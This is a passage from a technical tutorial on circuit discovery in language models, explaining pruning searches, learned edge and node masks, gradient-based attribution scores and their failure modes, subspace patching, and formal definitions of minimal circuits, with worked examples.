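Another way to save tests is to start with large cuts and shrink them after a rejection. The search might begin by removing a tenth of the parts at once. If the result fails, it restores them all and tries a cut half as large, and so on down to single parts. Software engineers use a similar method, delta debugging, to shrink an input that makes a program crash. Large cuts save the most time early on, when most of the network is irrelevant to the task. They can also succeed where single removals fail. In the example, removing E fails while F is present, but removing both together leaves the score at 4. Once the search is cutting one part at a time, it is the same as the basic loop and can end with the same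 final check. It still depends on order, because the order determines which parts are cut together.

A more careful loop would test every remaining part before each removal and remove the one that matters least. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes ACDC as working this way, but ACDC's pseudocode tests each edge only once. With n parts, the careful version could take n(n + 1)/2 tests, or about 500 million for the edges of GPT-2 small. It still would not always choose well. In the example, it would remove F, and then B, C and D would be tied.

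A search can also start with an empty circuit and add parts. In the example, only E raises the score by itself, so a search that always adds the most helpful part begins with E. No other part then helps by itself. If the search breaks ties alphabetically, it adds A and then B, which brings the score to 4.5. E is no longer needed, but removing it takes a round of pruning, which leaves A and B as the final circuit.

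*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) combines growing, pruning and random orders. The researchers studied a transformer with 3.2 million parameters that takes the recorded movements of a walking person and predicts what a radar would detect. Under the Doppler law, the radar signal's frequency shifts in proportion to the person's speed towards or away from the radar. The researchers rescaled this speed in the input and scored how closely the model's output followed the law. The full model scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect. They then searched its 18 attention heads and MLPs for circuits that kept a given proportion of that score.

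The search begins with a target of 30% and raises it in steps to 90%. At each step it:

1. starts from the circuit it found for the previous target;
2. adds whichever component most reduces the shortfall, until the circuit meets the new target;
3. prunes the components it has just added, in eight different random orders;
4. keeps the smallest of the eight results, or the best-scoring one if there is a tie.

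The circuit grew from three components at the lowest targets to nine at 90%. Trying several orders takes little computation and reduces the risk of missing the smallest circuit. In the six-part example, eight random orders would all miss the smaller circuit only about once in 6,600 searches. Trying several orders helps less when only a few of the possible orders lead to the smallest circuit. It also can't remove every unnecessary component in *LAWFUL*, because pruning never reconsiders components from earlier steps, so one added at 30% is still there at 90% even if later additions have made it unnecessary. Growing a circuit also involves arbitrary choices between similar parts. Two of the model's heads attend mainly to the start of the recording. One is in the smallest circuit, while the other joins only at 90%, and the researchers suggest that the two may be partly redundant.

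### Learning all the removals at once

Other methods don't remove parts one by one. They give every part an adjustable mask, which is 1 when the part is on and 0 when it is off, and train all the masks together by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises

loss of performance + λ × number of parts that are on,

where λ determines how much performance the search will give up to remove one more part. In the example, the circuit of A and B has a lower total than the circuit of A, C and D, because they perform equally well and it has fewer parts. A greedy loop never makes this comparison. Gradient descent can still end at the larger circuit, however. If training has already switched B off while C and D are on, turning B up slightly gains nothing and adds to the size, so the masks stay where they are.

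Gradient descent also cannot train a mask that can only be 0 or 1, because the mask has no intermediate values to move through. The usual solution is to let masks take any value between 0 and 1 during training and round them at the end. Cao, Sanh and Rush did this in 2021 in subnetwork probing, which finds parts of a model that hold enough information for a simple classifier to identify linguistic properties. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits by dropping the classifier, training the masks on KL divergence, and replacing ablated activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros. They compared ACDC with this method and one other pruning method. On a task of completing repeated names, among circuits with more than about 20 edges, ACDC's matched the model slightly better than others of the same size.

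### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, puts masks on edges instead of on nodes, where subnetwork probing puts them. This requires a change to how the model runs. Normally every component reads the same running sum of earlier outputs, but edge masks give each component its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. Edge Pruning therefore stores every earlier component's output separately and computes a new sum for each component that reads them, which takes a lot of memory.

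Each mask z depends on one trainable number, a. At every training step the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ(⅔ × ln(u / (1 − u)) + a)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × s − 0.1)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second line stretches s slightly beyond that range and cuts off the excess, so that a mask can reach exactly 0 or 1. When u is 0.5, a value of 3 for a gives a mask of 1, a value of 0 gives 0.5, and a value of −3 gives 0.

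Instead of a fixed λ, Edge Pruning uses a target t for the share of edges to remove. If r is the share removed so far, training adds the penalty

λ₁ × (t − r) + λ₂ × (t − r)²

to the KL divergence. The two λs are trainable as well, but in the opposite direction, so they grow when pruning falls behind the target. On GPT-2 small, t rises steadily for the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Its final value can be above 1, which is impossible to reach but pushes the search towards smaller circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues found that masks on edges alone had trouble reaching high sparsity. They added a mask for each node, which can cut all of the node's outgoing edges together.

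The last step rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The method averages all the masks, treats the average as the share of edges to keep, and looks for a cutoff that keeps this share. If four masks end at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the average is 0.5, so it keeps two edges, and any cutoff between 0.3 and 0.8 works. In practice the cutoff usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding changes the network, since the edge at 0.3 was partly open during training and is now shut, so the circuit's performance has to be measured again.

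The table compares Edge Pruning with ACDC on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from 30 sentence templates, both methods removed about 96.6% of the edges, and each run used one H100 GPU.

| Prompts | ACDC: time | ACDC: KL divergence | Edge Pruning: time | Edge Pruning: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | 46 minutes | 0.25 |
| 400 | 11.3 hours | 0.88 | 49 minutes | 0.22 |
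| 100,000 | Not run | Not run | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the number of prompts because it always takes the same number of training steps, whereas ACDC runs every prompt through the model for each edge it tests. ACDC's circuits were also poor by an absolute standard, since choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69. The gap between the methods was much smaller on easier tasks, such as a version of the indirect object task with a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time works well enough when the behaviour is simple.

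The result of Edge Pruning depends on the random starting point, though not on an order of removal. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it 12 times on each of three tasks. The circuits for each task were almost equally large and equally faithful, but two of them typically shared only 50–70% of the edges that appeared in either. The settings can also need adjustment. On the compiled list-reversing transformer, the search at first tended to prune too little or too much, and it found the correct circuit only after the researchers lengthened training to 6,000 steps.

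They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The method found a circuit of 1,041 edges, out of 3,872,820, for prompts that gave an instruction, and one of 1,464 for prompts that gave worked examples. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. With instructions, the circuit was right 79% of the time and the full model 82%. But the two gave the same answer only 90% of the time, on a task with only two possible answers, so the accuracy figures overstate how faithful the circuit is. It was also still too large to interpret, and the researchers analysed only a small region of the circuit for worked examples.

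### Step-function masks

Gao and colleagues avoid rounding by keeping every mask at exactly 0 or 1 throughout training. Each node has a trainable number, and the node is on if the number is positive and off if it is negative. Training therefore always measures the performance of a real circuit. Gao and colleagues used this method to find the circuits in their weight-sparse transformers, including the one that closes quotations.

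A small change to a node's number usually doesn't switch the node on or off, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gao and colleagues therefore compute the gradient as if the on-off step were a smooth sigmoid curve. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at zero but less than 0.01 at 5, so training mostly adjusts nodes close to switching. Training can also switch a node back on, which a greedy loop can't do.

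The result is not quite minimal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves a few nodes with almost no effect on the task, which they removed by hand from the circuits they interpreted. In the bracket-counting circuit, they also merged some apparently redundant nodes into one and rescaled it to compensate, which a search that only deletes nodes cannot do. They warn that merging requires caution because it can hide superposition, although they think it was harmless here.

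### Masks at several scales

Haider and colleagues train masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, for heads and for individual neurons, all in the same run. Each scale has its own penalty, which is smaller for whole blocks so that the search doesn't discard them too readily. For GPT-2 small, the method adds 55,465 trainable parameters to the model's existing total of about 124 million.

The masks use the same kind of noisy formula as Edge Pruning, but the rounding rule is different. A part stays if its mask is more likely than not to be above zero, so rounding can fully open a part that was almost closed after training. If a block is off, everything inside it is off too.

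On the year task, Haider and colleagues' method kept 28 of the 144 heads and 12% of the neurons inside the MLP layers, with a KL divergence of 0.006. When they ran Edge Pruning on the same task, its circuit involved 74 heads and had a divergence of 0.039. Comparing heads favours their own method, because Edge Pruning is penalised for the edges it keeps, whichever heads they belong to. Their method also needed less memory, about 6 GB compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning. However, its circuits don't show which of the remaining parts pass information to each other.

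The circuit for the indirect object task is harder to accept. It keeps 21 heads, all 12 MLP layers and two thirds of the neurons inside them. Its logit difference is 3.20, close to the full model's 3.18. But its KL divergence is 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for a random choice between the names, so its predictions must differ from the model's in other ways. Eleven of the heads are in the first layer and the other ten are in the last three layers, so the circuit contains none of the previous token, induction or S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found in the layers between. Either GPT-2 small can do the task another way, or the masks selected a combination of parts that gives the right answers in a way the model normally doesn't.

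### Choosing a method

Conmy and colleagues tested for this second problem by running searches on reset networks, which had lost the ability they gained in training. A good method should find no faithful circuit in them. ACDC largely passed this test, but subnetwork probing still reduced the KL divergence on the reset network with zero ablation and, to some extent, with corrupted activations. Training thousands of masks together gives a search more freedom to build a circuit that fits the data, whether or not the model uses it.

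A greedy loop is better for small graphs because every removal is based on a direct measurement, and anyone can repeat the run and see why a part stayed. Learned masks are better when there are many edges or prompts, or when parts can compensate for each other, because they evaluate removals jointly and their compute doesn't rise with each additional part to test.

Masks and a deletion loop also work well together. Masks can remove most of the network, and the loop can then remove what training missed, as Gao and colleagues did by hand. For the 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B, one pass of the loop would take about a thousand tests instead of 3.9 million.

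## Ranking parts by attribution, and when the score is wrong about causes

Binary search only works with a ranking of the parts. The direct way to get one is to ablate each part by itself and record how much the output changes, which takes one run of the model per part for every prompt. GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, has 2,235,025 edges (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *EAP-GP*), about 69 times as many as GPT-2 small. The numbers are higher still for smaller parts, such as neurons. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons, counting each neuron separately at each position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

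Researchers therefore usually estimate each part's effect instead of measuring it, and call the estimate the part's attribution score. Most attribution scores use gradients, which describe how fast the output changes when a value inside the model changes slightly.

### From ablation to a gradient

Suppose an edge carries the value e on the clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one. Let y(e) be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of this one value, with the rest of the model running on the clean prompt. Ablating the edge changes the metric by y(e′) − y(e). If y is close to a straight line between the two values, then

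y(e′) ≈ y(e) + (e′ − e) × dy/de,

where dy/de is the slope at the clean value. The last term is the estimated effect of the ablation:

attribution score = (e′ − e) × dy/de.

Edges in a transformer carry vectors, so computing the score means multiplying the change in each entry by that entry's slope and adding the results. If an edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the corrupted one, and the slopes are 0.5 and −0.1, the score is (−2 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.1) = −1.2. The predicted effect of ablating the edge is therefore a drop of 1.2 in the logit difference.

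The method takes little compute because a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives every slope in the model. All the edges into the same input share one slope, because the input is their sum. Scoring every edge therefore takes only one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass.

Mozer and Smolensky used a similar derivative to rank units in the 1980s. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the idea to the edges of language models. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), averages the scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, even though ACDC actually ablates edges and EAP only estimates the effect. On the third, ACDC with KL divergence did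 better.

EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the model and an unablated copy is zero, its lowest possible value, so the slope is zero for every edge. EAP needs a metric that does not start at a minimum, such as the logit difference.

Syed and colleagues also checked whether EAP did well because its estimates were accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real ablations. The scores also tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. A ranking can still be useful despite these errors if the important edges stand out. On the indirect object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

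### When the line is not straight

Two small functions show how the estimate goes wrong. In both, the edge changes from a clean value of 1 to a corrupted value of 0.

If y = e(1 − e), the output is 0 both at the clean value, e = 1, and at the ablated value, e = 0, so ablating the edge has no effect. But the slope is 1 − 2e, which is −1 at the clean value, so the score is (0 − 1) × −1 = 1. The edge looks important because y rises as e starts to fall from 1, and the estimate doesn't account for y falling back to 0.

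If y = min(1, 2e), the output drops from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the curve is flat for any e above 0.5, so the slope at the clean value and the score are both 0. This is called saturation. The part has already raised the output to its maximum, so a small change in e makes no difference, although removing the part does.

Integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on explaining predictions, corrects both errors by averaging the slope along the path from the corrupted value to the clean one. For e(1 − e), the slope falls linearly from 1 to −1, so the average is 0. For min(1, 2e), the slope is 2 on half the path and 0 on the other half, so the average is 1 and the score is −1. In practice researchers average over a few points, and the table uses e = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

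| Output | True effect | Gradient score | Integrated gradients, five points | Integrated gradients, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(1 − e) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| min(1, 2e) | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |

The exact version always works when only e changes, because adding up a function's slope between two points gives the difference between its values there. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use this version with ten points, changing one part's activation at a time and leaving the rest of the prompt clean. They found that the simple gradient score was accurate for most parts but underestimated the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Their method is slower because parts that depend on each other need separate passes, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the model.

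Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a cheaper version called EAP-IG. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the whole model on each blend:

score of edge from u to v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × average over k of the slope at v's input,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and blend k is k/5 clean and the rest corrupted, for k from 1 to 5. Because most of the blends differ from the clean prompt, EAP-IG can use KL divergence. However, blending moves every part of the model at once, whereas an ablation moves only one. EAP-IG would therefore not match real ablations exactly, even with an unlimited number of blends.

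### How the scores compare with real ablations

Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small, scoring edges by EAP, by EAP-IG, or by the real effect of ablating each one. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential to the circuit. Many of the heads it chose also had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input. Pruning these heads left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG did not have this problem, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task.

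EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the real values, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the real ranking. EAP-IG was better mainly at picking out the 50 or so most important edges, which matters more than ranking every edge correctly because most edges are nearly irrelevant.

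Whether real ablations gave the better circuit depended on the task. On the indirect object task, circuits based on real ablations quickly reached a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from the two gradient methods levelled off at 0.6. On a task that involved naming the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and the circuits based on real ablations were less faithful. Hanna and colleagues caution that EAP-IG may have scored well there by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely.

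Zhang and colleagues argue that EAP-IG still suffers from saturation. For one edge in the indirect object circuit, they found a slope close to zero on the first and last fifths of the path, so some of the five points gave almost no information. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model. At each step it moves the activation in the direction that brings the model's output towards its corrupted output fastest. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small with 97.5% of the edges removed.

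| Method | Indirect object: faithfulness | Indirect object: time | Later year: faithfulness | Later year: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 13 seconds | 96.3% | 12 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 50 seconds | 97.6% | 44 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 233 seconds | 99.8% | 211 seconds |

Integrated gradients need to count flat stretches, because the output does not change there. If all five points for min(1, 2e) fell on the sloping half, the average slope would be 2 and the score −2, twice the true effect. EAP-GP can overestimate in this way because it multiplies its average slope by the straight-line change in activation. This does no harm if it inflates the scores of the important edges similarly, but that isn't guaranteed.

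The advantage also did not appear in a broader comparison. Senthil Kumar wrote his own versions of all three methods and tested them on four behaviours in eight models. At comparable accuracy, EAP-IG gave the smallest circuits on average. Judging by his figures, EAP-GP's circuits were about 1.3 times as large, EAP's 2.3 times, and those from a random ranking 13 times. He had no published EAP-GP code to check against, so his version may differ from the original.

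On the MIB benchmark, attribution methods and trained masks outperformed other ways of finding circuits, and Senthil Kumar reports that EAP-IG is generally the best of the attribution methods there. In the 2025 competition based on MIB, some of the best entries combined methods. One of them, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), merged the scores that several methods gave each edge, for example by averaging them, and also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning. Using both techniques together gave the best overall results on the leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that filtering out parts whose contributions to the model's behaviour were unstable also helped.

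### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

A search can correct a score that is too high by ablating the part, but it may never test a part whose score is too low. Kramár and colleagues looked for important nodes with low scores in Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, and identified two common causes of the low scores.

One is saturated attention. A head compares a query with the keys at earlier positions and converts the results into attention weights between 0 and 1. When only one key changes, the weight on its position follows a sigmoid curve, which is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the comparison gives 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. The solution is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use gradients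 only for the steps after that. Doing this for all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two more forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a node's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, giving −9.99, the score is 0.01, a hundredth of the true value.

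To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute scores. If the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one, blocking that layer gives a score of 10. Blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. They divide the sum by 11 rather than 12 to allow for the node's own layer. The result is 0.92, so the node is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

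Cancellation between direct and indirect effects seems to explain some of the worst errors in Pythia-12B. Of the three neurons whose rankings improved most with the correction, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, but the third had no direct effect. The correction is less useful for scores averaged over many prompts, because the effects rarely cancel on all of them.

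Kramár and colleagues judged each method by how many runs of the model it took to find the most important nodes and confirm them by ablating them. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, including ablating nodes in blocks or random subsets, and their corrections improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't depend on matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about applying it to whole layers, because replacing a large part changes more at once and makes a linear approximation less accurate.

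### When exact effects mislead

A ranking can be wrong even if every score is exactly right. Suppose y = a + 3c − 3d, where c and d have the same value on every prompt because they compute it from the same input. On the clean prompt a, c and d are all 1, and on the corrupted prompt they are all 0. Ablating a changes the output by −1, ablating c by −3 and ablating d by +3. The gradient score and integrated gradients give the same numbers because y is linear in each variable.

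Ranked by the absolute value of their scores, c and d come above a. But c and d always cancel, so the output equals a on every prompt, and a alone reproduces the model exactly. A circuit that keeps only the two top-ranked parts outputs 0 on every prompt. The ranking is wrong because each part is tested while all the others are in place.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) ranked features in cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLP layers and express their computation in terms of a large number of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each can write to several later layers. PIE scores a feature by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by what it writes to each layer and by the gradient there, then summing over the layers.

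They compared this score with the feature's activation on the clean prompt and with the effect of ablating it. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the indirect object task when only the top-ranked features remain. Lower values are better.

| Ranking | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Real ablation of each feature | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
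| Gradient score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gradient score adjusted for pairs | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Ranking features by real ablation works well at first, but adding more features then hardly improves the circuit. On an average prompt, only about 255 features had any effect when ablated alone. Removing any other feature had no effect because the remaining ones compensated, so the ranking among those features was arbitrary. Ranking by the gradient score continued to add useful features, but a circuit of 200 features still recovered only 43% of the logit difference, so none of these circuits is a good copy of the model.

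The last row adjusts the ranking for features that work together. For a feature b near the cutoff and a feature c already in the circuit, the method calculates

synergy = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c),

where M is how much of the metric those features recover. A positive value raises b's rank. This rescued a feature that detects words starting with "J", which works together with a later feature that detects given names. With 50 features, the adjustment lowered the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22. The standard deviation is about 0.6, so this is a modest gain, and it disappears by 200 features.

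### Parts that only accompany the cause

A gradient score is zero for any part that isn't used to compute the output, even if the part correlates perfectly with it, so the common warning that attribution confuses correlation with causation needs qualifying for these scores. Suppose the output is y = a, and another part b equals a on every prompt but isn't used to compute the output. Changing b doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and so is the gradient score. Integrated gradients also give zero, because the slope is zero along the whole integration path. Correlation can still mislead researchers in other ways.

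This problem arises most directly when the score does not involve an intervention. One example is ranking features by how active they are. In the table above, the 200 most active features did about as well as the top 50 by gradient score. Another is ranking parts by how well a probe, a simple classifier trained on a part's activations, predicts some property. A probe on b would predict the output perfectly, so b would get the same rank as a. The probe's accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

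The clean and corrupted prompts can also differ in two properties at once. In a task on gender stereotypes that Hanna and colleagues studied, the clean prompt is "The nurse said that", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with "she", and the corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man". This changes the gender that the model associates with the subject, but it also means the subject is no longer a profession. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2, the head may carry information about gender, professions, or both. The score correctly measures the effect of the swap but doesn't show which property caused it.

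Two more prompt pairs would separate gender from profession. Replacing "nurse" with "carpenter" changes the stereotyped gender but still names a profession, while replacing it with "woman" keeps the gender and removes the profession. If the head carries only gender, ablating it should have an effect in the first pair and none in the second. Many prompt pairs change several properties at once. Kramár and colleagues, for example, tested recall of facts by swapping Barcelona for Beijing, which changes the city, country, continent and language.

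Substitute models can cause a third kind of confusion. Suppose the original model computes y = a, and b equals a throughout the text used to train a transcoder. The transcoder can learn to compute y = b instead and still match the original perfectly on that text. A gradient score in the transcoder then gives b full credit, and ablating b there confirms the score, but the original model doesn't use b. Their outputs differ only on prompts where a and b differ. For example, when a is 1 and b is 0, the original model outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.

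Chen and colleagues may have found a case like this. One of their transcoder features responds specifically to the name "Jacob" and largely duplicates the feature for words starting with "J". They suggest that training the transcoder may have introduced it as a backup, though they also consider another explanation.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) calculates the exact effect of one transcoder feature on another, but only with the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers held fixed, so the circuit often fails to explain why an attention head attends where it does. The graph also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If much of the computation passes through these nodes, the features may show only a small part of the mechanism. The software therefore lets users change a feature's value and see how the original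 model responds.

### The dispute over subspace patching

A part can also be a direction in a layer's activity, rather than a neuron or a head. Researchers often suspect that a model stores a property along some direction, and test this by replacing only the component of the activation along that direction, which is called subspace patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as if it had changed the property, while instead working through a dormant pathway that the model was not using.

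Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (p, q). The value p tracks the property, since it is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, but no later layer uses it. The output is y = q, and q is 0 on both prompts. Swapping in the whole corrupted activation therefore changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and leaves the output at 0.

Now patch only the diagonal direction, in which p and q increase equally. The clean activation (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which lies along the diagonal, and (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to it. The corrupted activation has (−0.5, −0.5) along the diagonal. Replacing the diagonal component gives

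(−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1).

The output falls from 0 to −1 because the patch uses the change in p to move q to a value it doesn't have on either prompt. Attribution scores are likewise zero for p, because the output does not depend on it, and zero for q, because it does not change, but −1 for the diagonal. A search for the direction with the largest effect could therefore pick one that plays no part in the model's normal computation.

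Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues observed in practice result from how they trained and evaluated their directions. If so, the problem may be less common than the original examples suggest, though Wu and colleagues agree that those examples advanced the field. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, but they ask for more evidence than a change in the output. In the example, patching the whole activation would provide that evidence, since a direction that carries the property should not have a large effect when patching the whole activation has none.

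### Checking a score

The simplest check is to actually ablate the highest-scoring parts. This catches errors like the one for e(1 − e), and it takes little compute because only those parts need testing. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination recovered the known circuit for Python documentation better than EAP alone.

There are too many low-scoring parts to test one by one, so Kramár and colleagues ablate random subsets of the nodes and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given node with that of subsets that leave it out. They use the difference to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any node missing from the top of the ranking. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can miss backup heads, which score low because they do little until the main heads are removed.

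Groups of parts have to be tested as well as single parts. In the example of y = a + 3c − 3d, ablating c and d together shows that the circuit can do without them. Their scores, −3 and +3, also suggest this because they add up to zero, but ranking by absolute value ignores the signs. When features can replace each other, their scores don't indicate whether the model needs at least one of them, and only ablating them together shows this.

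Finally, researchers can test on prompts that break the correlation. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of a small Pythia model on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 62% of the time and their gender 87% of the time.

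In this case the attribution scores were right about the classifier, because it did rely on gender. (A pruning search can settle on a shortcut for the same reason, if its prompts contain such a correlation.) The scores picked out a circuit of 67 features. After looking at the text that activated each one, the researchers judged 55 to be unrelated to profession. Ablating those 55 raised the classifier's match with profession to 88% and lowered its match with gender to 54%, close to chance. Ablating 55 random features changed almost nothing.

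## Testing whether the circuit is minimal

A search can run out of parts to remove while the circuit is still larger than necessary. In the six-part example, the greedy loop could stop at A, C and D even though A and B were enough. Whether such a result counts as minimal depends on the definition. Hadad, Katz and Bassan give four definitions in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, ordered from weakest to strictest. All four require the circuit to be faithful under the researcher's chosen test.

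- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal breaks faithfulness.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks faithfulness.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of parts, of any size, breaks faithfulness.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer parts.

### One network, four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

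v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six parts with ⊕ to produce its output. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. An ablated part contributes 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

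| Circuit | Strictest definition it meets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ to v₆ | Quasi-minimal | Removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ does not |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | No single part can go, but v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither part works alone, but v₁ is a smaller circuit |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | Only the empty circuit is smaller, and it always outputs 0 |

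The full network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal than the paper's example, v₁ to v₅. Removing any one of those five parts deletes v₁ or leaves another part without its partner, so the paper's circuit is also locally minimal.

This example also shows how badly a greedy loop can do. Starting from the full network, the loop can remove only v₆, so it ends with v₁ to v₅ whatever order it follows, although v₁ alone would be enough. Trying several random orders, which helped in the earlier example, makes no difference here.

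### Which search reaches which kind

Binary search over a ranked list finds a quasi-minimal circuit. The search keeps track of a number of removals that passes the test and a larger number that fails, and it stops when the two differ by one. The circuit left after the smaller number of removals therefore needs the next part on the list. With n parts, the search takes about log₂ n tests, but it does not show whether the circuit needs its other parts.

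A single greedy pass takes n tests. When the pass first rejects a removal, the current circuit is quasi-minimal, but later removals can make the part it kept unnecessary, so the final circuit may not be quasi-minimal. Repeating the pass until nothing changes gives a locally minimal circuit after at most about n²/2 tests.

Local minimality still allows removable pairs, which also occur in ordinary networks. Hadad and colleagues give the example of

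y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x,

where x is between 0 and 1, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The three terms are separate parts, and the output is x. Zeroing the first term gives 0, zeroing the second gives 2x, and zeroing the third gives 0, so the loop keeps all three. Zeroing the first two together gives x, which is exactly right. Adding more cancelling pairs makes the loop's result as large as you like, while the smallest circuit still has one term.

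### When one pass is enough

A greedy pass does much better if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case one pass always gives a subset-minimal circuit. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the pass ends with circuit C, and a smaller circuit C′ inside C is also faithful.
2. Choose a part p that is in C but not in C′. Since p is in the final circuit, the loop must have tested it and found that removing it broke faithfulness.
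3. At that moment the loop held all of C, and perhaps other parts. What remained without p therefore included all of C′.
4. C′ is faithful, and adding parts to it cannot break faithfulness, so removing p should have passed. This contradicts step 2, so C′ cannot exist.

The metrics researchers normally use are not monotonic, so adding a component to a circuit can lower its score. In the indirect object circuit, the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) have this effect. Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of 4.07 with both heads removed and 3.13 with only 11.10 removed. If the threshold is 3.20, which is 90% of the full model's 3.56, the circuit without either head passes, but restoring 10.7 makes it fail. Penalising scores both above and below 3.56 doesn't make the metric monotonic. With both negative heads and the induction head 5.9 removed, the score is 3.33, which is 0.23 too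 low. Restoring 5.9 raises the score to 4.07, which is 0.51 too high and therefore further from the full model's.

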